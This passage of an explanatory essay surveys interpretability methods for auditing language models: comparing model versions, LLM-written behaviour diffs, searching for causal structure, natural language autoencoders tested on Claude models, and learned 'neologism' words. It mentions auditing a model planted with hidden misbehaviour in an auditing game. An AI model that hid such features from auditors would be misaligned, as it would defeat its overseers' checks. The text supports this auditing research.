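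Julian Minder and colleagues found earlier that mixing unrelated text into the training weakens these traces. In Szablewski's eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four. Training on a narrow subject is evidently not the only cause of the traces.

Szablewski's team points out that many leading models have no natural earlier version to compare them with. Even when there is one, subtraction reveals only what changed, so a harmful feature that formed early in training and is in both versions largely cancels out.

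Auditors can also compare what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method based on sparse autoencoders with a simpler one, in which a language model describes how the behaviour of two models differs. After some improvements, the simpler method did about as well and typically found more abstract differences. It is useful for auditors who have no access to a model's internal activity.

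Both of Kempf's methods end in a description, so a difference that nobody can describe would be lost at that step. An auditor could still use the comparison to show that the two versions behave differently on certain inputs, and ask the developer to explain why before releasing the new one.

### Searching for structure before naming it

An auditor could also apply the tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose. The auditor would first look for structure that recurs and affects the model's output, and interpret it later. The effect doesn't have to make sense. In one of their invented examples, strengthening a structure makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

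Such an open search will produce many false discoveries by chance. If researchers test 1,000 structures for effects on 20 kinds of output and accept a 5% risk of error in each test, they should expect about 1,000 of them. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend choosing candidates on one set of data and testing them on another with a fixed procedure. Repeating the 5% test on new data would still leave about 50 false discoveries, so the second test has to be stricter. To switch a structure off, researchers also need a sensible replacement value, because setting it to zero may not be the same as removing it.

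Without the requirement that a structure affect the output, an auditor who relied only on labels could spend a long time on components that have little effect and miss an unlabelled one that matters. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages, in which some components of sparse autoencoders tracked understandable properties of the input but had little influence on the model's computation.

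The proposal is still untested. Even if it worked, auditors would have to judge from the model's behaviour whether an unnamed structure was harmful.

Natural language autoencoders also begin without a list, but they turn activity directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The reconstructing network recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity from the text descriptions alone.

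To check for a hidden code in the wording, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in what the descriptions mean. The content of the remaining 20% to 40% of the variation is unknown.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but cannot check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way.

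The method has helped in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and references to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. On the model from the 2025 game with four teams, auditing agents with this tool found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the model's training data.

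Three of the four people on Karvonen's team also worked on natural language autoencoders. The team re-examined four of the published case studies, including the Russian one, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved the auditors time, but these cases don't show that it can reveal a cause people would not have thought of.

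### New words for a model's concepts

John Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing human vocabulary is not enough for understanding language models and that people should add words to it. In their method, neologism learning, researchers start with a set of example answers and add an invented word to a model's vocabulary. They then adjust only the numbers in the model that represent the word, until the model responds to requests containing it with answers like the examples. Afterwards they can ask the model what the word means.

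*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a 2025 summary of this work, describes an early test in which the examples were very short, one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma 3 4B for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". They took this for a failure until they asked the model for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe. It replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, also gave an unusually brief recipe when asked for a "lack" answer.

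Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that looks wrong to people but works on models. The concept behind it is fairly familiar, since "curt" or "telegraphic" would describe the tiramisu recipe quite well. The example shows that the researchers' description, "single-sentence", was less accurate than they thought. They found this out by testing a definition they would otherwise have thrown away.

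In a test they call plug-in evaluation, the researchers replace the new word with the model's definition and check whether the model behaves the same way. This is useful because a definition can sound convincing and be wrong. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one definition mentioned truncated sentences and random characters, although an incorrect answer can be fluent. The summary gives no figures for how often definitions pass.

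A definition that passes may still be useless to people. "Lack" had roughly the right effect on Gemma, but an auditor who read it in a report would not know what the model was going to do. A stricter test would also ask people to predict the model's answers from the definition.

The method starts from examples, which the researchers chose in these experiments. The examples could also come from a component that nobody has managed to label. Researchers would strengthen the component, collect the resulting answers and train a new word on them. They could then compare the word's effect with that of the best definition that people or models can write. If the word worked better than every definition, the difference would roughly measure what the definitions leave out. It would not yet prove that the feature is untranslatable, because Hewitt and colleagues don't know under what conditions a model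 can define the words it has learned.
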